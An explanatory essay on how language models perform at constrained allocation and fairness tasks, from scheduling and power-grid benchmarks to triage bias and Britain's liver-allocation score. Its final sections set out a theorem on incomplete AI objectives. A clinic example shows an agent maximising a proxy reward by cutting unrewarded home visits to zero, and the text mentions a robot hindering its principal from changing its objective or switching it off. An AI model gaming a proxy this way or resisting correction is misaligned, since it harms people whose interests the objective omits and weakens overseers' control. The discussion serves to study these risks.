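In one problem, ten film scenes must each visit five crew stations, such as a sound stage and an editing suite, in a set order. Each station can handle only one scene at a time. Finishing each scene before starting the next follows the rules but takes 2,507 hours. The best known schedule takes 590 hours because scenes use different stations at the same time. A model could therefore get full marks for feasibility by scheduling one scene at a time, so that scenes never compete for a station.

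Some of GPT-5.5's answers may have been of this kind. Its feasible answers were typically 10.5% worse than the best known, but the mean was 740.6% worse, so some must have been very poor. A test of coupling should measure how good a solution is as well as whether it breaks a rule.

### Local limits and shared equations in a power grid

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) tested the same answers against both separate and linked constraints. They asked open models with about 8 or 32 billion parameters, working without tools, to run small electricity grids at low cost. Each generator's output and each connection point's voltage must stay within a permitted range. Power must also balance at every point, and whether it does depends on the voltages at neighbouring points.

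On the two smaller grids, which had 14 and 30 connection points, the models kept individual components within their limits 96–100% of the time, but they never satisfied more than 24.6% of the balance equations, and most satisfied under 5%. The 32-billion-parameter models did no better on the equations than the smaller ones. Training with rewards for meeting constraints raised the share of equations one model satisfied from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-point grid but lowered it from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-point grid.

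This looks like what one would expect if coupling were the obstacle, but the two types of constraint also differ in how much arithmetic they require. If the permitted voltage runs from 0.9 to 1.1, a model can write 1.0 everywhere and pass. A balance equation requires accurate calculation with several numbers, and a small error is enough to fail. The models were also far smaller than the best available, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

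The study shows how misleading an overall score can be. Most models satisfied 55–60% of all the constraints, but nearly all the failures were in the balance equations, and a grid operator could not use a plan that fails those.

### Writing the problem down for a solver

An organisation with a difficult allocation problem would rarely ask a language model to solve it unaided. Tso and colleagues say that stating the problem formally and running a solver is more reliable for most purposes. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compares the two approaches on 300 scheduling problems. The table shows how often five of the 13 models produced a valid schedule.

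| Model | Answering directly | Writing code for a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% |

Ten of the 13 models did better with the solver, some by more than 50 percentage points. GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer valid schedules with the solver, but its median valid schedule was as short as the best known. When it answered directly, its median valid schedule was 36.7% longer than the best known. The two medians may cover different problems, so the comparison is rough.

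A solver takes over the search for a good combination, but the model still has to state the problem correctly. If it leaves out a rule, the solver will solve the wrong problem. Different kinds of shared limit are also easy to confuse, and each needs a different formula. An operating theatre takes one patient at a time, a team of nurses can look after several patients up to some total, and a stock of blood runs down as people use it.

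Sharma and Sharma therefore designed a small language with seven kinds of statement, such as one that puts one task before another, and wrote a program that translates it for the solver. With this language, Qwen3.5-27B produced valid schedules for 55.3% of the problems, more than double its score with ordinary solver code. The problems and their coupling were unchanged, so much of the earlier difficulty must have been in writing the problems down.

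The models had only one attempt at each problem. An agent that could run its code, read the error message and try again would presumably fix some of the failures, especially for models whose code often crashed. Retrying would help GPT-5.5 less, because only 5.0% of its attempts failed to run. On about 42% of the problems, its code ran but produced no schedule or one that broke a rule. Unlike a crash, a missing rule will go unnoticed unless something checks the schedule against the original description.

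These figures cover models up to the GPT-5.5 generation and do not include GPT-6. A model's score can change greatly with one new version or a different output limit, so the percentages should not be read as current limits. The researchers also did not give the same problems to people. Vasileva remarks that a limit of five or six constraints is close to estimates of human short-term memory, but a person writing under 12 constraints could count the words and revise the draft. Human schedulers might do worse than the models on most of these tasks, or much better on some.

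### Kidney exchange

Software has for years handled kidney exchange, a highly interdependent allocation problem. A person who needs a kidney may have a willing donor, often a relative, whose blood group or tissue type is incompatible. Two such pairs can trade, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Each pair can take part in only one trade, so choosing one trade rules out others.

Suppose there are four pairs, A to D, and the only possible trades are A with B, B with C, and C with D. If a coordinator starts with B and C because they are the best match, two patients get kidneys, and A and D have nobody left to trade with. If A traded with B and C with D, all four patients would get kidneys, but to switch to that plan the coordinator would have to cancel the trade between B and C.

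Several countries, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, run national schemes that use optimisation software to compare whole sets of exchanges. An efficient method for two-way exchanges alone has existed since the 1960s. Adding three-way exchanges makes the problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But in 2007 the computer scientists David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm described a program that could find the best set of exchanges in simulated pools of 10,000 pairs.

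The software can do this because doctors can state the interactions simply, as a list of who could give to whom, and because people have already decided what to maximise. They might maximise the total number of transplants or give priority to patients who are hard to match. The British scheme has favoured two-way exchanges, partly because longer ones are more likely to fall through. Once a scheme has settled its objective, strong coupling between trades is a reason to use the software, since a person considering one trade at a time could easily leave A and D without a kidney. Doctors still check the plan, and some proposed transplants never take place because a late test finds a mismatch or a patient falls ill.

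### What "degrades predictably" can mean

Vasileva's formula predicts only how the average success rate of a particular group of models declines as more constraints of the same kind are added. Each added constraint multiplies the success rate by a factor that ranged across individual models from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus. After 11 added constraints, the formula would leave under 3% of the original rate with the lower factor and 77% with the higher one. DeepSeek's factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877 in a run with a larger output allowance.

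Models also decline in different ways. Kutomanov's review describes a test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. Some declined steadily as the number of words increased, while others, such as o3, were almost perfect up to a critical number and then deteriorated quickly. An official who had tested o3 only below that number would not have seen the decline coming.

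There is no comparable formula for coupling. The power-grid results and Grok 4's collapse suggest that linked constraints give some models more trouble than separate ones, at least without a solver. But these results aren't enough to predict how well a given model would allocate hospital beds, even if we knew the number of interactions between patients or the treewidth of those interactions.

More interaction does not always make a problem harder, even for a solver. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) describes random logic puzzles with 75 yes-or-no variables. Each constraint involves three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular value. A solver quickly finds an answer when there are few constraints, and quickly proves that there is none when there are very many. It has to do the most work at about 4.26 constraints per variable, or roughly 320 constraints in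 all.

These puzzles suggest a way to test coupling, because researchers add constraints while keeping the number of variables fixed. But the added constraints also make the puzzles longer, so a language model has more to read. A better experiment would keep the length fixed too.

Each problem could give a city 20 projects of equal cost and enough money for ten. The prompt would list each project's separate value, followed by 37 statements about pairs, such as how much less a bus route and a cycle path are worth together than apart. In the least coupled version, all 37 interactions would be zero, so the city could rank the projects by their separate values. The other versions would use one set of interactions, multiplied by 1, 2 or 4. Every version would contain the same number of projects and statements.

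A computer can check every possible package, so the researchers would know exactly which one is best. They could score each answer by where it falls between the average package and the best. They could also record how much value the city would lose by ranking the projects separately, which measures how much the interactions matter to the decision.

The arrangement of the interactions could also vary. If the projects stood in a line and each interacted with the next two, there would be 37 interactions and, leaving aside the shared budget, a treewidth of 2. Placing 37 interactions at random would usually give a higher treewidth. If models did worse on the random version, the number of interactions could not explain the difference.

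The models should also calculate the total value of packages that the researchers have already chosen. That task requires the same reading and much of the same arithmetic, but no search. A model that gets the totals right and still picks poor packages has trouble finding good combinations.

The experiment should compare a model answering directly, an agent that can use a solver and correct its code, and experienced budget officers with a spreadsheet and an hour. If accumulation were the whole problem, scores would stay about the same as the interactions grew stronger. If coupling were the problem, the model answering directly should do steadily worse, while the agent should score about as well as before if it copied the numbers correctly. The officers' scores would show whether people do better.

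## How AI divides resources when there is no agreed best answer

The city in the proposed experiment wants to maximise a single total, so a computer can find the best package and score every other package against it. People who divide aid, hospital beds or organs often have no agreed total to maximise. They are making a joint allocation, a single decision that divides a limited resource among several claimants, and they may want incompatible things from it. Until someone chooses a standard for judging the allocation, nobody can say whether an AI's decisions get worse as a problem becomes more polycentric.

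### Twelve units of aid

Suppose a government has 12 units of aid for two equally poor districts. Each unit brings a gain of 3 in the first district and 1 in the second. Four common standards lead to three different divisions.

| Standard | Aim | Units | Gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | The largest sum of gains | 12 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 36 |
| Equality of outcome | The same result for everyone | 3 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 18 |
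| Priority to the worst off | The best result for whoever ends up with least | 3 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 18 |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another's share to their own | 6 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 24 |

A minister who gives everything to the first district and one who gives both districts a gain of 9 are each correct by their own standard. If an AI drifted from a 6-6 split to a 12-0 split as its problems became more complicated, the total gain would rise from 24 to 36. A researcher who measured only that total would report an improvement, even though the second district had lost its entire share.

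Equality of outcome and priority to the worst off give the same division here, but they can give different ones. Suppose the second district can use only 5 units. Strict equality then gives the first district 1⅔ units, so that both gain 5, and leaves more than 5 units unused. Priority to the worst off gives the first district the other 7 units, because this takes nothing from the second. Milder versions of priority give extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everyone else. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the gains, for instance, gives the districts 9 and 3 units.

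The standard also affects how strongly the districts' claims interact, and so how polycentric the aid budget is. Suppose a new road lets the second district gain 2 from each unit. Maximising the total still means giving everything to the first district, and an even split of the units stays even. But equal outcomes now require 4.8 units for the first district and 7.2 for the second, so under that standard a change in one district alters both shares.

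People may also have good reason to change their standard as a shortage gets worse. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) compares two ways of allocating ventilators, one that starts with the patients who would gain most and one that starts with the most vulnerable. If there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, some of them go untreated under either policy. Starting with the vulnerable then leaves the worst-off patients no better off, and starting with those who would gain most produces more benefit overall. When ventilators are less scarce, starting with the vulnerable can be the better policy. An AI that changed its priorities during an epidemic would not necessarily be making a mistake, but the hospital would need to know about the change.

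### A leaderboard for allocators

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested which of two standards language models follow when they have to balance both. A model hands out tasks one at a time to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. If a recipient fails a task, the model can give it to another. Each task stands for a chance to work, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off. There are 63 cases of 50 tasks each.

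Efficiency is the number of successes divided by their cost, which depends on how much text the recipients write. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient gets, which is 0 if all get the same number and close to 1 if one gets everything. If half the recipients shared the tasks evenly and the rest got none, it would be 0.5. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The scores below differ slightly from what the average efficiency and average Gini coefficient would give, presumably because Shi and colleagues scored each case separately.

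| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Simple rule: best record so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Giving each task to whoever had received the fewest so far outperformed every model, and choosing at random outperformed 15 of the 20. Conversational skill did not predict the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on a popular leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, but came 19th on this test.

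Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, sacrificing equality to maximise total output. The figures only partly support this. GPT-5-High's allocations were far less equal than random ones but only about 30% more efficient, while the rule that followed recipients' records was more than three and a half times as efficient as random choice. An effective utilitarian would have produced much more output with that much inequality. The models fell short partly because several of the strongest chatbots relied on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when the recipients' results didn't support them. The models also saw only the three most recent turns, while the simple rules kept a complete tally.

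The ranking depends on the choice to multiply the measures of equality and efficiency. Of the 20 models, Grok 4 divided resources second most equally but least efficiently, so it would rank second on equality alone and last on efficiency alone.

Small changes to the instructions changed how the models divided resources. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising a reward for equal allocations, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models and reduced efficiency. The threat affected Claude Sonnet 4 most, raising its equality score by 0.23 and reducing its efficiency by about a quarter. Appeals to fairness as a value had much less effect. An official who shortened an AI's answers to save money could therefore change who gets what without meaning to.

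The recipients compete, since only one can have each task at a time. But a recipient's success at one task doesn't depend on who received the others, and the number of recipients never changes. So the leaderboard can't show whether allocations get worse as coupling increases.

### Pirates judging their shares

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the same allocations. Each of 150 people answered ten questions as one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Seven models then answered the same questions in the same order.

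In one example, one of four pirates values the whole treasure at $236 and her own share at $73. Her share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total to her. It is envy-free only if she values no other pirate's share at more than $73. Items such as diamonds and rum barrels can't be divided, so a division that is envy-free for everyone may not exist. Economists therefore also use weaker standards, including one that allows a pirate to envy another's share as long as removing a single item from that share would end the envy.

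Models and people both found envy-free shares most acceptable, then proportional shares, then shares that met only a weaker standard. But the models accepted shares much less often. People who could see everyone's share accepted 86% of the shares that were proportional or nearly so, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the seven models, accepted 19%.

The models' answers matched those of individual people 55% to 67% of the time. A coin toss would match about half the time, and a perfect match was impossible because people disagreed among themselves. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most with one another. More capable models did no better, and Phi-4, a small model, matched people more often than GPT-5.6-Terra did.

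The wording of the question affected both people and models. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time when asked directly, but chose to keep it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. The second figure may be a poor measure of fairness, since someone can think her share fair and still want a better one. DeepSeek-R1 moved the other way, accepting its share 25% of the time when asked directly and keeping it 46% of the time when offered a swap. The written reasoning of three models suggests that the question determined which standard they applied. When a model could see only its own share, it usually checked whether it had a quarter of the total, but when asked about swapping, it mostly considered what it would gain.

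These results matter for the proposal to let AI agents bargain on people's behalf. When a swap would have helped one pirate without hurting the other, the models took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But agents like these might reject a share their owner would have accepted. Most of the models also never gave anything up for another pirate's benefit, while a substantial fraction of people did.

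Judging one's own share is different from dividing things among others. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how GPT-4o and other models of that time divided things among others. The models favoured total benefit and envy-freeness and tolerated large inequalities of outcome, unless the instructions asked for fairness. The recipients in this test did compete, because each item could go to only one of them.

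### Different answers to the same question

An AI that divides beds, organs or budgets can fail in three ways that call for different remedies. It may contradict itself, apply a standard that nobody knows about, or openly apply one that the public rejects. None of the experiments varied coupling while keeping everything else fixed, so they leave open whether these failures grow as coupling increases.

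Many tests of AI in triage don't involve patients competing for resources. The benchmark in *TRIAGE* (2024) takes its correct answers from the systems doctors use to sort casualties after a disaster. Those systems mostly classify each patient by their own injuries, so they rate urgency but don't determine who gets the last bed. The published version, *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, reports that most of the six models beat random guessing and that giving them ethical principles made them worse. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with doctors on whether each patient could leave intensive care. This test also considers each patient separately, even though a discharge often matters because someone else needs the bed.

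In an experiment in *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a model chose which of two homeless households in St. Louis should get long-term supported housing, with the other going to an emergency shelter. A program combined many such choices into a ranking of up to 698 households. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the same records, the correlation between its two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers, which makes the results poor evidence about leading models.

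A model can also contradict itself within a single run, by preferring household A to B, B to C and C to A. Turning these answers into a ranking means breaking the circle somewhere, and a household's place may depend on where. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), three small models compared pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency patients. The model whose rankings varied least between runs, Qwen2.5, usually had the most circles, so a hospital that checked for only one kind of inconsistency could choose a model with more of the other.

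The share of triples that formed a circle stayed about the same as the number of candidates grew. The study's design made this likely, because the researchers drew the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, and a random sample contains the same share of circles on average. The models also saw only two candidates at a time, regardless of the size of the group. The result is therefore not evidence that inconsistency stays the same as the problem gets larger. Even with a constant share, the number of contradictions to resolve grows quickly, because 30 candidates form 4,060 triples and 500 form more than 20 million.

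Coupling could make inconsistency spread further. Suppose an AI dividing the Timken pictures overestimates the Cézanne's value to the Metropolitan as 8 instead of 6. If the other figures stay as they were, the AI picks the division worth 16 instead of the one worth 17, and both pictures change places, although the total value falls by only 1. If the Gallery instead valued the pair at 20, the pictures wouldn't interact, and the Gallery would get both despite the same error. On a coupled problem, two runs of an AI may be almost equally good in total but assign people very differently, so that a patient has a bed in one run and none in the other.

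People are inconsistent too. Members of the public who were shown basic facts about ten pairs of homeless households sometimes favoured the household at greater risk and sometimes the one more likely to do well, and larger models did much the same. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which draws on interviews about allocating kidneys, questions whether people have stable preferences for an AI to learn. An AI's inconsistency is easier to measure because researchers can give it the same case again with no memory of its first judgement, which they can't do with a caseworker.

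### Standards nobody announced

An AI can be highly consistent and still apply a standard that nobody chose. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model 30,618 times to choose which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as an early specialist appointment. The instructions said both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but the patients differed in details such as race, age, occupation and whether they had donated to the hospital.

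These details affected which patients were selected, though they should have made no difference. The table shows how far each one moved a patient's chance of selection from 50%, compared with an otherwise similar patient.

| Detail | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Major donor | Not a donor | −18.0 |
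| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service job | −19.5 |

The model's choice on a repeated prompt matched its most common answer 92.9% of the time, so random variation explains little of this. It also picked the first patient listed in 76.6% of cases, an inconsistency that repeating the same prompt can't reveal. Gandhi and Balas point out that some ethical theories would support favouring disadvantaged patients. But a hospital that used the model without adopting such a policy would be favouring them without knowing it. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the model had to choose and could not draw lots or refer the case to a doctor.

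The way a model is asked to choose can also introduce a standard without anyone noticing. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records of real patients waiting for a kidney. For each of 20 kidneys, three models either picked one of 15 candidates or ranked them all. When the researchers withheld height, weight and blood type, Gemini 2.0 Pro chose Black candidates less often when picking one recipient but placed more of them near the top when ranking. A hospital that used only one of these procedures would not have found the discrepancy.

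Models do not share a single hidden standard either. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), every model put justice above other medical values and mostly understood it as equal distribution. The leaderboard reported nearly the opposite, a preference for output. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) includes a case where a health budget can pay for either a screening clinic or a children's palliative wing. Pure utilitarianism favours the clinic, while a duty to relieve the worst suffering may favour the wing. The health board can learn little from a model's recommendation unless it knows which view the model followed.

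An AI's hidden standards are probably harder to find when each assignment affects the others. If an AI chooses which of two patients gets an appointment, an auditor can change one patient's job and see whether the choice changes. If it assigns 40 beds together, the same change might move ten patients, and the auditor can't easily tell which moves reflect a hidden preference and which are knock-on effects.

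Human institutions also have hidden standards, but sometimes in the other direction. Hospitals have often given better access to wealthy and well-connected patients. In St. Louis, official vulnerability scores were little better than chance at predicting which families and young people received intensive housing help. Some of this was due to what housing was available on the day, but caseworkers also use their own judgement. In medicine there may be no well-supported standard to follow. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* make no recommendation on whether to use a formal triage tool when intensive care beds run short, because the evidence is insufficient.

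Participatory budgeting can make the standard explicit. Residents vote on local projects that compete for one public budget. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), models act as the planner and choose which projects to fund. In one example, a model explained that it had ranked the projects by benefit per unit of cost, and its allocation matched that of a simple algorithm using the same rule. Others can criticise the method because the model explained it. Suppose a city has 10 million to spend, one project costs 6 million and is worth 9, and two others cost 5 million and are worth 7 each. The method picks the first project, which leaves too little money for either of the others, although those two together are worth 14 and fit the budget.

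Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, instead had models write the rule for dividing the money. On more than 600 real budgets from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, these rules generally produced more total benefit than existing ones, with similar fairness. A city can read such a rule and vote on it before it knows which projects will win, and a fixed formula gives the same result for the same inputs. People still have to decide how much total benefit to give up for fairness.

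### Disagreement with the public

In other experiments, the models follow a clear standard that most people reject. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who need the same kidney and are alike except that one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history, and most of the rest left the choice to chance. The 19 model configurations mostly left it to chance. Those that reason before answering picked the patient without the harmful habit only 9.4% of the time.

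In related scenarios, the models rated patients' responsibility for their habits at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But the models judged it unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis. Their written reasoning usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. This position is coherent and many doctors might share it. Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the public is right.

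Models don't always choose a coin toss. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier models almost never took that option when two candidates differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 6% or less for each model. If an AI gives every hospital the majority's answer, a reasonable minority view may disappear from practice.

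The models in that study mostly agreed with people when patients differed only in age or drinking, and disagreed more when several details varied at once. The extra details gave the models more to weigh about each patient, but the patients' claims still depended on each other only because both needed the same kidney. The result therefore doesn't show that disagreement grows with coupling.

Coupling can raise the stakes of a disagreement even if it doesn't make one more likely. In the kidney exchange with four pairs, suppose the public wants B and C to trade because they have waited longest, while the software maximises the number of transplants. The public's choice leaves A and D without kidneys. If B and C were the only pairs, everyone would agree to let them trade. People who are asked only about B and C may not realise they are also deciding about A and D, so a poll on separate cases is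 a weak guide to how the public would want all the kidneys allocated.

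## What happens when an AI's objective leaves out affected interests

After a hospital chooses a standard for dividing its resources, it still has to turn that standard into a proxy objective, a goal that an AI can measure and that stands in for everything people care about. The AI can achieve this goal perfectly and still harm people whose interests the goal leaves out, even if the AI has all the local knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked.

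### Twelve staff hours

Suppose a clinic has 12 nurse hours a day for vaccinations, blood tests and home visits to frail patients. Spending h hours on any one service is worth 10√h, so one hour is worth 10 and four hours are worth 20. The clinic can easily count vaccinations and tests but has no good measure of home visits, so it rewards an AI agent only for the first two. The agent starts with a rota that favours home visits and changes it step by step.

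| Vaccinations | Blood tests | Home visits | Rewarded value | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | 20.0 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 28.3 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 44.7 | 58.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

At first the reward and the total rise together, because home visits had more than their share of hours. A manager who reviewed these early results would have good reason to trust the agent. After the even split, the reward keeps rising while the total falls, and the final rota is worse than the one the agent started with. The agent keeps taking hours from home visits because only hours spent elsewhere add to its reward.

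If each service had its own nurses, trained only for that work, the agent would gain nothing by taking hours from home visits, because those nurses couldn't give vaccinations. It would also have no reason to organise the visits well, so someone else should keep control of that rota.

Leaving home visits out of the objective is harmful here because the services share a limit on staff. A shared limit may make the calculation only slightly harder, and any current AI could find the split of six, six and zero. A problem can therefore be easy for an AI to solve but still bad to delegate with an incomplete objective. Other interactions may reduce the harm. For instance, if blood tests let doctors treat frail patients earlier, those patients get back some of what they lose.

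### The theorem

Management writers had long warned against rewarding only part of what one wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies the general conditions under which any omission from an AI's objective becomes harmful.

The model has a person, called the principal, and a robot. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, whose levels are s = (s₁, …, s_L), and her utility U(s) rises with each of them. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. In the clinic, C(s) is the total hours minus 12. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and maximizes it within the limit.

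Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, as home visits do in the clinic. Their main theorem concerns how bad things can get. Suppose that for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Loosely, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a level B such that if b_k < B, full optimisation brings the principal's utility down to u or lower. In other words, if something omitted can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed incomplete objective will eventually do any amount of damage. Without compactness, the guarantee fails.

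Diminishing returns are one reason the condition may hold. If every clinic hour were worth 5 wherever it went, every rota would be worth 60, and ending home visits would not lower the total, even though the frail patients would lose their visits. The theorem concerns one principal's utility, so a loss to one group can go uncounted when a gain to another offsets it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work, which is a serious gap when applying the result to polycentric problems.

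The model's other assumptions matter too. It assumes that increasing one good never frees resources for another, whereas vaccinating nurses might free up hours by reducing sick leave. It also assumes that the robot never stops at a result that is good enough. Damage can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can fall very low. Home visits can't fall below zero hours, so the clinic loses at most 11 compared with the best rota. If a rule guaranteed two hours of home visits, the clinic would lose only 1.1. But home visits would then get exactly two hours, because the agent would treat the minimum as a target.

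### Changing the objective during operation

One remedy in the paper is to stop the robot from affecting omitted attributes at all. The other is to let the principal replace the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off.

Each time the principal sets a new objective, she should reward the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). This is the extra utility from a little more of an attribute, relative to how much of the shared limit it uses. In the clinic, sensitivity is 5/√h. On the inherited rota it is 5 for vaccinations and tests but only about 1.6 for home visits, so the manager should reward the first two. At the even split it is 2.5 for all three, and she should stop the agent. If she notices only when home visits are down to two hours, she can reward home visits alone until they catch up.

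This guarantees an improvement only if the robot does not waste resources, change the world faster than the principal can react, or hinder her from changing its objective. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately is the safest course in the worst case. Combining the two remedies can in theory lead to the best possible state.

The proof also assumes that the principal knows how much every attribute currently matters to her, including those she has left out. The clinic's manager knows about home visits but can't put everything into the objective at once. Regular updates to the objective help much less with an interest that nobody has noticed.

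### Britain's liver score

Britain allocates livers with a score that has a similar gap, though the score is a statistical formula, not an AI agent. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible, introduced the scheme in March 2018 for livers from donors who had died by brain death. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to need. Now super-urgent patients and a few other groups come first, and the Transplant Benefit Score ranks most of the rest.

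According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One model predicts how long the patient would live on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would live after a transplant. The score estimates the net gain in survival from a transplant.

That gain covers only the first five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. A hypothetical example of two patients who need the same liver shows the effect.

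| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 12 | 30 |
| Gain within five years | 4 | 2 |
| Full gain | 11 | 27 |

Counting only five years puts the older patient first, while counting all the years would put the younger one first. The limit would do no harm if there were enough livers for both.

Researchers found a similar pattern when they modelled scores for 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease on the usual British scale, but the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a five-year maximum of about 1,826, but predicted survival without one was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

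The complaints about the objective and the predictions are separate. If younger patients really can wait longer, putting older patients first follows from the aim of preventing deaths, and the objective omits the years of life after the fifth. But the researchers also warned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate, which a more complete objective would not correct. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reported what looks like a prediction error. When they added cancer to a simulated patient's record, the patient became less likely to receive an offer.

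Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. That figure doesn't show how much of the extra wait the algorithm's score caused.

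The authority replied that the shortage forces hard choices and that it aims to save as many lives as possible, according to a paraphrase in agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. Allen and colleagues' findings supported this defence, as deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years without worse survival after transplants. Narayanan and colleagues also accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one. Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of the time the scheme was running.

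The score also leaves out quality of life. One patient quoted by the charities waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa. Relieving such symptoms adds nothing to the score unless it also lengthens the patient's life.

The authority has adjusted the scheme slowly. It built the score on models from 2014 and updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. Updating one scheme can also affect another. When the authority introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally included an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change affected how many patients appeared as candidates.

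A formal review in 2025 proposed larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to the review's draft, supports the draft's recommendations to stop counting age as an unadjusted factor and to make the score reflect quality of life. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the critical letter about cancer.

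Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on updating the objective before much harm builds up. In the scheme's first ninety months, surgeons transplanted 4,924 livers from brain-dead donors, and updating the objective later cannot reassign those livers.

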